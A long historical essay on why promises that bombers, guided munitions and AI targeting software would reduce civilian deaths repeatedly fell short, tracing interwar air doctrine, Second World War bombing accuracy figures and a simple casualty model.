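# Why promises that new military technology would reduce civilian harm repeatedly failed

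## What was promised, and what decides how many civilians die

For about a century, airmen, officials and arms manufacturers have argued that new technology would let armed forces win wars while killing fewer civilians. They made this argument for long-range bombers, then for bombs guided by laser or satellite signals, and most recently for artificial intelligence (AI) software that helps officers choose targets. Weapons did become far more accurate, but the results for civilians repeatedly fell short of what was promised.

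In 1921 Giulio Douhet, an Italian officer and one of the first theorists of air warfare, argued that bombing cities would end future wars so quickly that they might prove more humane than earlier ones. He claimed that bombing would bring victory "with less bloodshed" (quoted in Sewall, *Chasing Success*, 2016). By December 2001, American aircraft had been bombing Afghanistan for two months, mostly with guided weapons. On 11 December, President George W. Bush told cadets at the Citadel, a military college in South Carolina, that these weapons "offer great promise" and that American forces were now striking "with fewer civilian casualties" (White House, *President Speaks on War Effort to Citadel Cadets*, 2001). In June 2025, engineers from the software company Palantir demonstrated a program that searches many sources of data for signs of civilians in or near a proposed target. AI of this kind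 could make checking targets faster and more accurate, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, which traces the hope of a less deadly kind of war back to the airmen of the First World War.

These statements contain two different promises. The precision promise is that better technology will make individual bombs hit military targets and nothing else. The short-war promise is that bombing will be so swift or so terrible that the enemy gives up early, and fewer people will die in total than in a long ground war. Douhet made the short-war promise, and he wanted bombers to attack civilians. Bush and Palantir made versions of the precision promise.

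Some American airmen promised both accurate bombing and quick victory. *Beneficial Bombing* (Clodfelter, 2010) describes Army officers such as Billy Mitchell and Edgar Gorrell, who had seen the slaughter on the Western Front and wanted to use military technology to reform war. They believed technology "would guarantee that bombs hit only the intended targets", and that destroying a few essential industries would then end the war with little loss of life. Mitchell expected air power to win more quickly and cheaply than armies or navies could (Clodfelter, in Meilinger's *Paths of Heaven*).

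The two promises need different evidence. Investigators can check the precision promise raid by raid, by finding out where the bombs fell and who died. To check the short-war promise, they would have to compare the actual war with one that nobody fought, so its defenders can nearly always reply that the alternative would have been worse. The promises can also conflict, because a commander who believes that terror shortens wars has a reason to bomb a city centre, which the precision promise rules out.

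"Failed", for both, means that results fell short of the promise. It doesn't mean that nothing improved. By historical standards, Sewall writes, modern US-led air campaigns cause "surprisingly few civilian casualties", and the figures bear this out. NATO's bombing in Bosnia in 1995 caused tens of civilian casualties, its 1999 campaign over Kosovo killed about 500 civilians, and its 2011 campaign in Libya reportedly killed fewer than a hundred. A single American raid on Tokyo in March 1945 killed more than 100,000 people. (Technology does not deserve all the credit for the difference: these were much smaller wars, with much narrower aims.)

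But expectations grew faster than the weapons improved, according to *Creating Great Expectations* (2018) by Conrad Crane, a historian at the U.S. Army War College. The American air force of the Second World War called its method "precision bombing", which meant aiming at a particular military or industrial target, whatever the bombs hit. Crane argues that the phrase created expectations that the technology of the time could not meet. Capabilities have since increased greatly, but he still considers "surgical air strike" an oxymoron.

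How badly a promise failed also depends on how much the speaker claimed. Bush spoke of "fewer" casualties, which can be true despite many errors, but a guarantee that bombs will hit only their targets is false as soon as one misses. Part of the disappointment therefore arose because audiences heard more than the speaker had said, though officials did much to encourage this. In 1991 the US government released film of "smart" weapons manoeuvring to their targets in Iraq, and Sewall thinks the footage left a lasting impression that the United States could fully control the effects of war.

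### How a strike comes to kill civilians

Before an attack, somebody has to decide that a person, vehicle or building is a lawful military target. A better bomb cannot correct a mistake in this step, called target identification. During the 2026 war with Iran, a strike on a primary school in Minab killed 175 people, most of them girls between 7 and 12. News organisations that investigated concluded that US forces had most likely carried it out, and a preliminary inquiry blamed outdated intelligence, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare*.

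Strike rules are the orders that set who may approve an attack, on what evidence, and how many civilian deaths they may accept in advance. These rules vary a great deal. David Deptula, a retired general who had led air operations in Afghanistan, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that in the first stage of the war there, the four-star general in charge of US Central Command had to approve every bomb. For Iraq in 2003, the US military set a cut-off of 30 civilian casualties, which meant, according to the journal Alternatives Humanitaires, that pilots could kill up to 29 civilians for one "high value" target. In Gaza, the Israeli military reportedly raised its limit from one civilian to 15 for each high-level Hamas operative.

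Only after these decisions does accuracy come into it. Accuracy is how close a weapon lands to its aiming point, and the usual measure is the circular error probable, or CEP: the radius around the aiming point within which half the weapons fall. A CEP of 10 metres means that half of them land within 10 metres. It does not by itself reveal where the other half go. If the errors scatter evenly around the aiming point in a bell curve, about 94 percent of the weapons fall within twice the CEP. So if a round target has a radius equal to the CEP, half the bombs will miss it, and an engineer who halves the CEP will cut the misses to about 6 percent. (Real weapons also suffer broken guidance units and wrongly typed coordinates, which no bell curve describes.)

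A guided weapon is a bomb or missile that steers after release, for example by laser or satellite signals. The blogger benvanroo, who argues in *V-2 Rockets, Teslas, and Iran* that AI will save lives in war, considers the problem of CEP (circular error probable, a measure of accuracy) largely solved, because a satellite-guided bomb now lands within metres of its aiming point. On this view, the remaining problem is the intelligence that determines where to aim. Critics of AI targeting make a similar distinction. Under the technical definition in the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision*, a strike can be "precise" simply because it hits its intended target, regardless of who was inside.

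Even a bomb that lands exactly where it was aimed, on a real military target, throws blast and fragments into whatever is next to it. Armed forces use the term "collateral damage" for harm to civilians near a target they attacked as military. Sewall traces the term to efforts in the 1950s and early 1960s to model the effects of nuclear explosions.

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, places three basic duties on attackers. Distinction requires them to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the military ones. Proportionality forbids an attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate. Precaution requires them to take constant care to avoid or minimise civilian harm, for instance by verifying the target and choosing a weapon and time that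 endanger fewer people.

None of these duties forbids every civilian death, so a strike can be lawful and still break the promise. In 1991 American aircraft bombed the Amiriyah bunker in Baghdad, a military facility where civilians were sheltering, and killed hundreds of them. The attackers believed they were hitting a military objective, and Sewall reports that the strike's legality was little debated but that it did enormous damage to the United States. She explains that lawyers look chiefly at what the attacker intended and could have known, while most other people look at how many died. Advocates of each new technology promised less civilian harm, so the fair test of their claims is the harm that resulted.

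### A simple account of the toll

A simple calculation with invented numbers helps show how these parts fit together.

Suppose that an air force carries out N strikes. A share m of them miss (this is the miss rate), and each miss kills a civilians on average. The remaining strikes hit their aiming points. Among those hits, a share w land on misidentified targets and kill b civilians each. The other hits land on genuine military targets and kill c bystanders each. Total civilian deaths, D, are then:

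D = N × [m·a + (1 − m)·(w·b + (1 − w)·c)]

Suppose that half of 100 strikes miss (m = 0.5) and that each miss kills 2 civilians. Suppose also that one hit in ten is on a misidentified target (w = 0.1) and kills 5 civilians, while a hit on a correct target kills 1. The 50 misses kill 100 civilians. The 50 hits kill an average of 1.4 each (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1), or 70 in total, so the 100 strikes kill 170 civilians.

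If the same air force gets much better weapons and only one strike in twenty misses (m = 0.05), misses kill 10 people instead of 100. But the 95 hits, at 1.4 deaths each, now kill 133, for a total of 143. The miss rate has fallen by 90 percent, but the death toll has fallen by only 16 percent.

The outcome is very different if each miss kills 20 people, as it might when bombs go astray over crowded housing. The same improvement in accuracy then cuts the toll by 78 percent, from 1,070 to 233.

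| Deaths per miss (a) | Miss rate (m) | Deaths from misses | Deaths from hits on misidentified targets | Deaths from hits on correct targets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 100 | 25 | 45 | 170 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 10 | 47.5 | 85.5 | 143 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 25 | 45 | 1,070 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 100 | 47.5 | 85.5 | 233 |

Greater accuracy therefore helps most where misses were the main cause of civilian deaths. Each strike that turns from a miss into a hit prevents *a* deaths but causes *w*·*b* + (1 − *w*)·*c*, which is 1.4 in this example. The net gain per converted strike is 0.6 of a life when *a* = 2 and 18.6 lives when *a* = 20. If the bombs that miss mostly fall in fields, so that *a* is only 1, the better weapons raise the toll from 120 to 138, because more bombs reach places with people in them.

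Once misses are rare, greater accuracy can prevent few further deaths. If engineers eliminated misses altogether, the improved air force's toll would fall only from 143 deaths to 140. If intelligence officers instead halved the share of misidentified targets, it would fall to 124. If commanders instead halved the deaths around correct targets, by using smaller bombs or refusing to strike when families live next door, it would fall to about 100. The number of strikes also matters. At 1.43 deaths per strike, the improved air force would kill as many civilians in 119 strikes as it did in 100 with the old weapons.

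The formula leaves out people who die later because bombing cut off their water, power or medical care. In practice, its variables also don't change independently, because a new weapon affects the decisions of the people who use it. An officer with a more accurate bomb may choose a smaller one, which lowers b and c, or may approve a target on a crowded street that would once have been ruled out, which raises c and probably N.

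## How interwar airmen came to promise precision

The most famous early theory of bombing did not depend on accuracy. In *The Command of the Air*, Douhet (1921) conceded that bombers would never be as accurate as artillery, but called such accuracy "unnecessary" because their targets should always be large. He calculated that if 100 kilograms of explosive, incendiary or poison-gas filling destroys everything within 25 metres, 10 tonnes would destroy a circle 500 metres across, which has 100 times the area. Metal casings would double the weight to 20 tonnes, which ten aircraft could carry at two tonnes each. The crews had only to scatter their bombs evenly. With 1,000 such bombers, half of them flying on any given day, an air force could destroy 50 city centres a day.

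Accuracy hardly mattered in Douhet's calculation, since a bomb that landed in the wrong street still hit the city. He expected the bombed population to rise up and demand peace before their army and navy had mobilised. He claimed that such wars might prove more humane because they would be short. The First World War had exhausted both sides, he argued, because each had time to recover from every blow. He thought half the destruction would have ended it if inflicted within three months, and a quarter if inflicted within eight days. He didn't explain where these fractions came from.

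His evidence about civilians was thin too. Mourners at a funeral for air-raid victims in Brescia had panicked when one of them mistook a bird for an enemy aircraft. But Treviso took some 1,500 bombs in 32 raids between 1916 and 1918, and Italy fought on. (Douhet's theory allows for this, because he held that bombs must fall all at once to break a population. It also means that the war had never tested the theory.)

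Hugh Trenchard, who led Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) through the 1920s, cared just as much about frightening civilians, but he justified it in legal terms. He said that the "moral effect" of bombing, meaning its effect on morale, outweighed the material effect by twenty to one. Venable, in *The Royal Flying Corps, the Western Front*, describes that ratio as "seemingly wrought out of thin air". In a memorandum to the other service chiefs in May 1928, Trenchard denied that air power could finish a major war alone and called it illegitimate to bomb a city merely to terrorise its people. But he thought it "an entirely different matter" to terrorise munitions workers into staying at home. He argued that crews could lawfully bomb factories, docks and railway stations in the middle of a city if they took reasonable care, and that any panic nearby was the inevitable result of a lawful operation.

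Trenchard's staff were blunter in private. In July 1923 Air Commodore T. C. R. Higgins proposed that the RAF state openly that it would attack the enemy's civilian population. The deputy chief of the Air Staff, J. M. Steel, answered that he and Higgins hardly differed about the value of moral effect. But he insisted that the RAF keep to the rules and "attack military objectives in the vicinity of populated areas", which would produce the effect they wanted. British airmen could therefore treat a raid as lawful because of what the crews aimed at, regardless of the harm to people living nearby. American airmen reached a similar formula about a decade later, with the help of a machine.

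### The Tactical School and the bombsight

In the United States, the Army owned the land-based bombers. Its commanders wanted aircraft to scout and support troops, and the Navy wanted them to help its ships defend the coast. The airmen wanted a separate service, so they needed a task that only they could perform. In *Rhetoric and Reality in Air Warfare*, Biddle (2002) argues that the pursuit of independence heavily shaped interwar thinking in both Britain and the United States. The RAF had to defend the independence it had won in 1918, and the American airmen had not yet won theirs. Both argued that modern urban societies were so fragile and interdependent that bombing could make them collapse. Biddle finds that this idea rested more on assertion than on established fact.

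The American version developed at the Air Corps Tactical School at Maxwell Field in Alabama, where the Army's air branch gave its best mid-level officers a nine-month course. At first the school's teaching was close to Douhet's. In a 1926 text, instructors presented attacking a country's whole population as a way to win at the least possible cost. By the early 1930s some lecturers were teaching what became known as the "industrial web" or "industrial fabric" theory. They argued that a modern economy depends on a few kinds of installation, such as oil plants, transport hubs and ball-bearing factories, so bombers could cripple the whole economy by destroying those few. Instructors studied the power grids and transport of American cities to find the weak points of foreign ones.

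*'The most humane of all weapons'* (Goddard and Larkin, 2023) explains that the theory also suited the school's position in the Army. A series of official decisions had required air doctrine to support the ground forces. Airmen could present an attack on the factories behind an enemy army as support for their own army, while flying their own campaign far beyond the front. They still had to justify long-range bombers to Congress and the War Department as weapons of coastal defence, but according to *Daylight Precision Bombing* (Correll, 2008), the school's theorists "did not bother with such pretense".

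A power station is much smaller than a city, so the industrial web theory, unlike Douhet's, needed accurate bombing. Two companies, Norden and Sperry, were building bombsights that seemed to make it possible. The Norden sight came from the Navy, which wanted to hit battleships. As late as December 1928, the office of the Air Corps chief insisted that sights were not an integral part of an aeroplane.

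A bombardier using one of these sights found the target through a telescope, set corrections for wind drift and the aircraft's speed, and fixed the target in the crosshairs. The sight calculated the release point, and a link to the autopilot flew the aircraft there. Correll cites an example worked out by the historian Stephen McFarland. A B-17, the four-engined bomber on which the Air Corps pinned its hopes, flies at 160 miles an hour and 23,000 feet and drops a 600-pound bomb. The bomb leaves the aircraft 8,875 feet short of the target and falls for 38 seconds. If the speed setting is wrong by two miles an hour and the altitude by 25 feet, the bomb misses by 115 feet. Wind during the fall adds further error.

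In the 1930s airmen and their admirers liked to claim that an Air Corps bombardier could drop a bomb into a pickle barrel from high altitude. Theodore Barth, president of Carl L. Norden Inc., may have coined the phrase. In 1940 Barth said that his company did not regard a 15-foot square as "a very difficult target to hit from an altitude of 30,000 feet". That year, the average Air Corps bombardier missed by 400 feet from 15,000 feet in everyday practice.

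If those misses scattered evenly around the aiming point in a bell curve, only about one bomb in 2,800 would have landed in Barth's square, even though the bombs were dropped from half his altitude. The best bombardiers did much better than average, but in good weather and over huge bull's-eyes painted on the ground.

While the public heard that bombers could drop a bomb into a pickle barrel, the officers who planned the air war knew that a single bomber would probably miss a small target. In 1941 four of the school's leading advocates of precision drafted the air plan for a war with Germany. Based on training results, they gave a heavy bomber at 20,000 feet a 1.2 percent chance of hitting a 100-foot square, so they allowed about 220 bombers for a 90 percent chance of destroying a target that size.

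The airmen also misled themselves. The Air Corps concluded, on very thin evidence, that its new bombers flew too high and too fast for fighters to catch, and so would need no escort. Biddle explains that such beliefs survived partly because both the British and the Americans set rules for their exercises that tilted the results towards what they already believed about bombers. Both also watched the air fighting of the late 1930s, especially in Spain, but largely dismissed whatever did not fit, arguing that these were not "first-class" wars between major states. She attributes this less to dishonesty than to people's tendency to fit new information to what they already think, which is stronger when their organisation's future depends on it.

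### Where the moral claim came from

The Tactical School also taught that its kind of bombing was the morally decent kind. The usual explanation is that American scruples produced the doctrine. Holland, in *Fighting with Conscience*, sees "a uniquely American sense of morality" in the school's theory. James Patton Rogers, in his history of American precision warfare, traces the doctrine to the horror of the First World War, according to Wavell Room's *#WavellReviews Precision by James Patton Rogers* (2024). Strategic Studies Quarterly's *Precision*, a review of the same book, stresses Rogers's idea that precision is a "social construct" reflecting Americans' belief that their country is exceptional.

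Many political scientists say that the norm against attacking civilians was weak before 1945 and grew stronger afterwards, until the public and officials demanded careful bombing, which guided weapons made possible. Realists, who explain military choices by power and interest, answer that air forces aim at military targets because that works better, and that moral arguments don't drive the choice.

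Goddard and Larkin argue, contrary to the usual account, that American airmen committed themselves to precision bombing before they took up the language of "discrimination", the duty to spare civilians, which lawyers call distinction. To test this, they coded each speaker's moral argument about air power in 79 articles and editorials published between 1922 and 1935 in the New York Times and international law journals. The two authors and a research assistant double-coded the set. Goddard and Larkin also read hearing transcripts, lectures and officers' letters.

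From 1925 to 1935 the moral arguments divided almost equally. Some speakers wanted to restrict or ban bombing because it killed civilians. Others thought bombing was moral because hitting civilians would end wars quickly or frighten nations out of starting them. Army and Navy officers were prominent among the critics, and they had a stake in the matter. Captain William Pye told a presidential board in 1925 that if Americans seriously considered the morality of strategic bombing they would reject it, and so remove the "principal excuse for an independent air service". Billy Mitchell was on the other side. Although he had faith in bombs that hit only their targets, he wrote in 1924 that it might be necessary to intimidate the civilians of a certain area.

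Then the airmen changed their argument. By 1934 the industrial web theory had moved to the front of the school's texts. In one text from that year, the instructors warned that a country that bombed cities would face the "wrath of world opinion". Haywood Hansell, who later helped draft the 1941 plan, told students that breaking an enemy's will did not mean "the indiscriminate bombing of women and children". Henry "Hap" Arnold, who became chief of the Air Corps, went further and called the bomber "the most humane of all weapons" when used with proper understanding. Goddard and Larkin report that the case for terrorising civilians almost disappeared from the press.

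Scruples alone cannot explain this sequence. Whatever was uniquely American about American morality was presumably there in 1926, when the same school recommended attacks on the whole population. The airmen's own testimony also favours Goddard and Larkin over the usual account. In 1934 Harold George, an instructor at the school, told a federal commission that military targets were better than civilian ones, and that the reason was not that bombing civilians might violate "some precept of humanity". Hitting industry simply got better results. (Some of his colleagues, Hansell among them, seem to have cared sincerely about sparing civilians.)

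Still, the norm had some influence before the airmen adopted it. Pye could use it against them in 1925 because his listeners already accepted it, and the instructors who feared world opinion in 1934 were responding to outside pressure. The dates are also too close together to show that doctrine came first. The school promoted its theory and warned about world opinion in the same year, and the B-17, which Goddard and Larkin count among the technologies that opened the way, did not fly until 1935. Goddard and Larkin's coded sample stops in 1935, so their claim that the rival argument then vanished from the press rests on selected examples. One of those examples fits that claim poorly, because in May 1936 Hanson Baldwin of the New York Times still predicted that raids on cities would be an integral part of future wars and might decide them.

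The realist account fits George's testimony well, but it doesn't explain why officers judged effectiveness so differently. The Navy, for which Norden had developed his sight, gave up on high-altitude bombing and turned to dive bombing. The Air Corps kept the method that could give it an independent mission.

Goddard and Larkin make a weak argument against the realists, that the Americans later suffered heavier losses in daylight precision bombing than the British did in bombing cities at night. German defences did shoot down or damage 198 of 291 bombers at Schweinfurt, but over the whole offensive, by Correll's figures, the American Eighth Air Force lost 1.5 percent of its attacking aircraft and RAF Bomber Command lost 2.5 percent. In January 1943 Ira Eaker, the American bomber commander in England, talked Churchill out of opposing daylight raids, mainly with the military argument that the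 Germans would be under attack day and night.

The officers' letters are better evidence. In September 1944 Carl Spaatz, another leader of the American bombing campaign, complained to Arnold that the RAF wanted the Americans "tarred with the morale bombing aftermath". In January 1945 Eaker urged that history should never convict them of "throwing the strategic bomber at the man on the street". The two men were protecting their service's reputation, which they had come to think depended on precision. They were not giving in to popular pressure, since the American public was by then increasingly willing to accept civilian deaths.

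The evidence suggests that airmen were drawn to precision because they wanted independence, and that they took the language of their promises from an existing norm. Sewall finds a similar mixture in the 1990s. The US Air Force worked to reduce civilian deaths partly because foreign governments and publics expected it, and partly because it wanted to keep air power a tool of first choice. She writes that its airmen did not change for moral reasons, since they believed they were already behaving ethically.

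### From counting the dead to checking the procedure

That belief was possible because the test of ethical bombing had changed. Before the 1930s, critics judged bombing by whether civilians died. Goddard and Larkin argue that once airmen had tied the norm to their doctrine, the test became whether crews followed precision methods against a military target, so a raid could pass even if it killed a great many people.

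Even a raid that counted as precision bombing could drop most of its bombs off target. Arnold calculated that the way to destroy a single target was to send forty B-17s in formation and have them drop all their bombs in one salvo. In 1941 another air commander, using a set of canal locks as an example, estimated that nine hits would take more than 120 bombers and over 1,000 bombs. About 99 percent of those bombs would miss the locks.

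After the bombing of Dresden in February 1945 brought accusations of terror bombing, Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, asked for photographs of the city to establish that the objectives had been "as usual, military in character". Curtis LeMay, whose bombers burned Tokyo the following month, reported that the fire raids were meant to destroy industrial and strategic targets concentrated in the cities, not to bomb civilians indiscriminately. Officers who had once promised to spare civilians could now say they had kept that promise because they had aimed at military and industrial targets.

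Between the wars, some people proposed that air forces should not bomb cities at all, and others wanted to confine aircraft to supporting troops near the front. Either rule would have limited what crews could bomb, however carefully they aimed.

Goddard and Larkin give precision doctrine most of the credit for the change, which is probably too much. Steel and Trenchard were already judging raids by their aiming points in the 1920s, without any precision bombsight. Trenchard borrowed his reasoning from older naval practice, in which shelling a defended port also killed civilians and destroyed their property. The Americans added a device that made the claim to careful aim believable. Still, the doctrine had a serious effect on later promises, because an officer who asks only whether the crews aimed at a military target never has to count the dead, and so cannot find out that the promise has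 failed.

### Britain expected far more deaths

The RAF knew that its crews could not reliably hit small targets, and some commanders concluded that crews should aim at crowded places. In a staff exercise in March 1933, Air Vice-Marshal Sir Tom Webb-Bowden planned a war against an imaginary confederation of France, Belgium and the Netherlands. He reasoned that with scattered targets, a small force, uncertain weather and doubtful accuracy, knocking out any service essential to the enemy would take far too long. So he chose targets in the most thickly populated areas and assigned 60 percent of his bombs to Paris. In February 1942 the RAF made the morale of German civilians the primary object of its bombing.

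British officials had to consider what an enemy with the same ideas would do to London. Planners assumed fifty casualties, dead and injured, for each ton of bombs the Air Ministry expected to fall. On that basis, the Ministry of Health estimated in 1938 and 1939 that it might need between 1 million and 2.8 million hospital beds, depending on how long patients stayed. The Home Office calculated that coffins would take 20 million square feet of seasoned timber a month, and considered mass graves and burning bodies in lime instead.

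The bombers killed thousands, but nothing on that scale. In September 1941 Churchill complained to Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, that the Air Staff's pictures of destruction had "greatly misled" the government before the war. The government had provided 750,000 beds for air-raid casualties, he wrote, and had never needed more than 6,000. His first figure may be too high, since the hospital scheme's target in 1939 was 300,000, but even that was fifty times the number needed.

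The mistake had consequences well before the first raid. Churchill thought that the exaggerated picture had depressed statesmen and contributed to their desertion of Czechoslovakia in 1938. Biddle, who quotes the exchange, notes that the RAF's bold claims for the bomber helped preserve its independence but also deepened public fear of the next war.

Before the war, British planners greatly overestimated how many people each bomb would kill, and American publicists greatly underestimated how often bombs would miss. Both errors made the bomber look more formidable than it was, which suited the air forces. Over Europe in 1943, American bombs landed on average 1,200 feet from the aiming point, three times the error in practice bombing in 1940.

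## From practice range to combat: bombing accuracy in the Second World War

Most of a bombsight's work comes down to one multiplication. A bomb keeps the forward speed of the aircraft that drops it, so the bombardier has to release it early. The right distance is the aircraft's speed over the ground times the seconds the bomb will spend falling. In the McFarland example that Correll cites, the B-17 covers about 235 feet every second. Multiplying that by the bomb's 38 seconds of fall gives roughly 8,900 feet, close to McFarland's 8,875. (These numbers ignore air resistance. A real bomb lags behind the aircraft, and bombardiers corrected for that with tables for each type of bomb.)

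The same multiplication shows how a small mistake causes a wide miss. An error of two miles an hour is about three feet a second, which over 38 seconds moves the bomb about 110 feet. The 25-foot error in altitude changes the falling time by only a fiftieth of a second, which adds about five feet. Together they make up McFarland's 115 feet. Other mistakes cause larger misses. A bombardier who releases one second late overshoots by 235 feet, and if the gyroscope that holds the sight upright leans by a single degree, the bomb lands about 460 feet off target. The misses caused by errors of speed and angle also grow with altitude.

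### How many bombers for one target

The officers of the Air Corps Tactical School allowed for scatter. Hansell, in *Integrating Strategy, Air Doctrines, and War Plans*, recalls that they drew up tables of hit probabilities from peacetime practice, which crews flew in daylight with the target in plain view. If bombs scatter around the aiming point in a bell curve that is equally wide in every direction, the share that lands within a distance r is:

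share within r = 1 − 2^(−(r/CEP)²)

When r equals the CEP, the exponent is −1 and the share is one half, as the definition of CEP requires. For a target much smaller than the CEP, the chance of a hit is approximately proportional to the target's area divided by the square of the CEP. Doubling the CEP therefore cuts each bomb's chance of hitting to about a quarter.

The number of drops follows from the chance of a single one. If each drop hits with probability p, then n separate drops all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A planner who wants to be 90 percent sure of at least one hit sets that expression to 0.1 and solves for n:

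n = ln 0.1 / ln(1 − p)

The planners who drafted the 1941 air plan estimated that a single drop had a 1.2 percent chance of hitting a 100-foot square. At that rate, a 90 percent chance of at least one hit takes 191 drops. Their own figure was about 220 bombers. A 15 percent reserve for aircraft that never reached the target, which the next year's planners added, would explain the difference almost exactly. If the crews' error doubled, the chance of a hit per drop would fall to 0.3 percent and the requirement would rise to 766 drops.

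The planners expected bombing error to more than double in combat. Watts (1984), in *The Foundations of US Air Doctrine*, quotes Hansell's account of how they multiplied the practice error by 2.25 to allow for fighters, anti-aircraft fire and other combat conditions. This multiplier, taken from British experience in early daylight raids, gave them a CEP of about 1,250 feet. The number of bombers needed rises with the square of the error, so the 220 bombers become about 1,100, all for one target the size of a large house plot. Hansell gave this account long after the war and may have remembered the forecast as more accurate than it was. But American crews recorded an average error of 1,200 feet over Europe in 1943, so the most committed believers in precision bombing seem to have forecast its average error almost exactly.

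American air planners grew more hopeful after the first raids. In August 1942 President Roosevelt asked how many aircraft the country would need to control the air completely. Hansell led the team that wrote the reply, the War Department's *A.W.P.D.-42* (1942), which went to the Army's chief of staff on 9 September. The Eighth Air Force, the American bomber force in England, had flown its first raid on 17 August, so the planners had about three weeks of evidence when they declared accurate daylight bombing under fire "perfectly feasible".

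The planners set out their reasoning in Tab C, an annex to *A.W.P.D.-42*. Average errors on the early raids had run from 390 feet to 2,890 feet. After weighing the "obviously wild shots" against the bombs that fell close, the planners settled on 1,000 feet as the error to expect in the long run. That was 1.5 times the practice error of the units then leaving for Europe, a much smaller allowance for combat than the factor of 2.25 used the year before. Reducing the error from 1,250 feet to 1,000 cuts the number of bombs needed by more than a third. The planners had a reason for optimism, since the 97th Bombardment Group, which flew the raids, had trained badly and its bombardiers had hardly practised. They gave less weight to a reason for caution, which was that the raids had been few and all over occupied countries, not Germany.

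For each target the planners chose the exact structure to destroy, the right bomb for it and the number of hits it would take. Then they worked out how many bombs would give a 90 percent chance of getting those hits in one mission. One of their worked examples was the Goldenberg power station in Germany. They planned to drop 1,728 bombs from 20,000 feet, in 432 releases of four bombs each, and expected these results:

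| Where the bombs would land | Bombs | Share of all bombs |
|---|---|---|
| Turbine house | 19 | 1.1% |
| Boiler houses | 70 | 4.1% |
| Switch house | 10 | 0.6% |
| Other buildings of the plant | 165 | 9.5% |
| Off the plant | 1,464 | 84.7% |

Even on a mission that went exactly to plan, about 85 percent of the bombs would miss the power station. The planners expected 173 bombs to land so far away that they left them off the diagram. With a CEP of 1,000 feet, those bombs would fall more than 1,800 feet from the aiming point. The planners expected a larger share of bombs to hit large targets. At the submarine yard in Kiel, they expected 2,104 of 3,360 bombs to hit the slips or the buildings, though only 242 would hit the slips.

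They expected bombs falling near the aiming point to do "a tremendous amount of incidental damage", and they counted that as a benefit. At Goldenberg and Kiel, they meant damage to the rest of the works. Tab C has no estimate of what the bombs would do beyond the works' perimeter or of how many people lived there.

### What the crews achieved

The Army Air Forces defined "the target area" as everything within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. That circle covers 72 acres, so a bomb could land inside it and still miss the factory. According to *An Eighth Air Force Bombardier Looks Back at Operations Analysis*, fewer than 15 percent of the Eighth's bombs landed in the circle in October 1942, and more than 60 percent did two years later. Correll gives 16 percent for 1943, rising to 60 percent by 1945, and 31.8 percent for the Eighth overall. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945) put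 the overall figure at about 20 percent, with a peak of 70 percent in February 1945.

The last column below gives the CEP that would produce each share if the bombs scattered in a bell curve.

| Bombs counted | Share within 1,000 feet | Matching CEP |
|---|---|---|
| Eighth Air Force, October 1942 (*An Eighth Air Force Bombardier Looks Back at Operations Analysis*) | under 15% | over 2,050 feet |
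| Eighth Air Force, 1943 (Correll) | 16% | 2,000 feet |
| All bombs aimed at precision targets (United States Strategic Bombing Survey) | about 20% | 1,750 feet |
| Eighth Air Force, whole war (Correll) | 31.8% | 1,350 feet |
| Eighth Air Force, October 1944 (*An Eighth Air Force Bombardier Looks Back at Operations Analysis*) | over 60% | under 870 feet |
| Best month, February 1945 (United States Strategic Bombing Survey) | 70% | 760 feet |

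Two of these figures, 20 percent and 31.8 percent, seem to be conflicting averages for the same war. Cloud is the most likely explanation. The hobby site WW2 Weapons' *Bombing accuracy* reports that when cloud covered less than half the sky and crews aimed by eye, an average B-17 group put 32.4 percent of its bombs inside the circle and an average B-24 group 30.4 percent. Correll's 31.8 percent falls between the two, which suggests that it describes bombing in fairly clear weather. The site is a weak source, and Correll writes as if his figure included bombing by radar. But the two averages can be consistent. For example, if crews bombing through cloud put 5 percent of their bombs in the circle (an invented figure), the overall share would be 20 percent if about 56 percent of the bombs fell in clear weather.

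The figures for 1943 are harder to reconcile. The 16 percent does not follow from the 1,200-foot average error, although Correll treats it as a consequence. If bombing errors followed a bell curve, a CEP of 1,200 feet would put 38 percent of the bombs within 1,000 feet. If the 1,200 feet is a mean distance, as "average circular error" normally was, the expected share is about 42 percent.

If the bombs did not scatter in a bell curve, their distribution would have to be very strange to fit these figures. If half the bombs fell within 1,200 feet and only 16 percent within 1,000, then a third of them landed in a ring 200 feet wide, about five times as densely as in the circle it surrounds. A few bombs that landed very far from the target would not explain the figures either. They raise the mean, so for a given mean the other bombs must have fallen closer.

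The two figures more likely describe different sets of bombs. Analysts may have computed the average error only from bombs that fell near enough to plot, and the 16 percent from all the bombs dropped. In that case the average covered only about two bombs in five, and the rest fell too wide to be included. The forum thread *B-29 high altitude accuracy* offers some support. A contributor who had read official accuracy reports noted that they left out "mission failures", raids on which no bomb came within a certain distance of the aiming point. A forum post is thin evidence for this explanation. Still, anyone who judged the bombing by the 1,200-foot average would have thought it more than twice as good as the share of bombs on target implied.

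### Why combat was so much worse than practice

Altitude explains a little of the gap between practice and combat accuracy. In 1940 the average bombardier missed by 400 feet from 15,000 feet. If errors grow in proportion to altitude, the average miss from 20,000 feet would be about 530 feet. The remaining 670 feet or so of the gap came from combat, weather and the crews.

Cloud caused much of the inaccuracy, since a bombardier had to see the target to put it in the crosshairs. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey also lists fog, smoke screens and industrial haze as causes, and concludes that bad weather and enemy action hampered most of the bombing over Germany. On cloudy days crews could aim with radar, which the Americans adopted from the British. Radar let them bomb when they would otherwise have turned back, but the bombs could land almost anywhere in a town.

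German defences made bombing less accurate even when they shot down no aircraft. Anti-aircraft guns kept the bombers high and made crews want to spend as little time as possible over the target, although the bombsight needed a steady approach. Fighters forced the bombers into tight formations so that their gunners could protect one another. A formation dropped its bombs in a pattern about as wide as itself, and the Survey's investigators found that only part of such a pattern could fall on a small target. The rest landed on neighbouring factories, built-up areas or open fields, and whether they killed anyone depended mostly on what surrounded the target.

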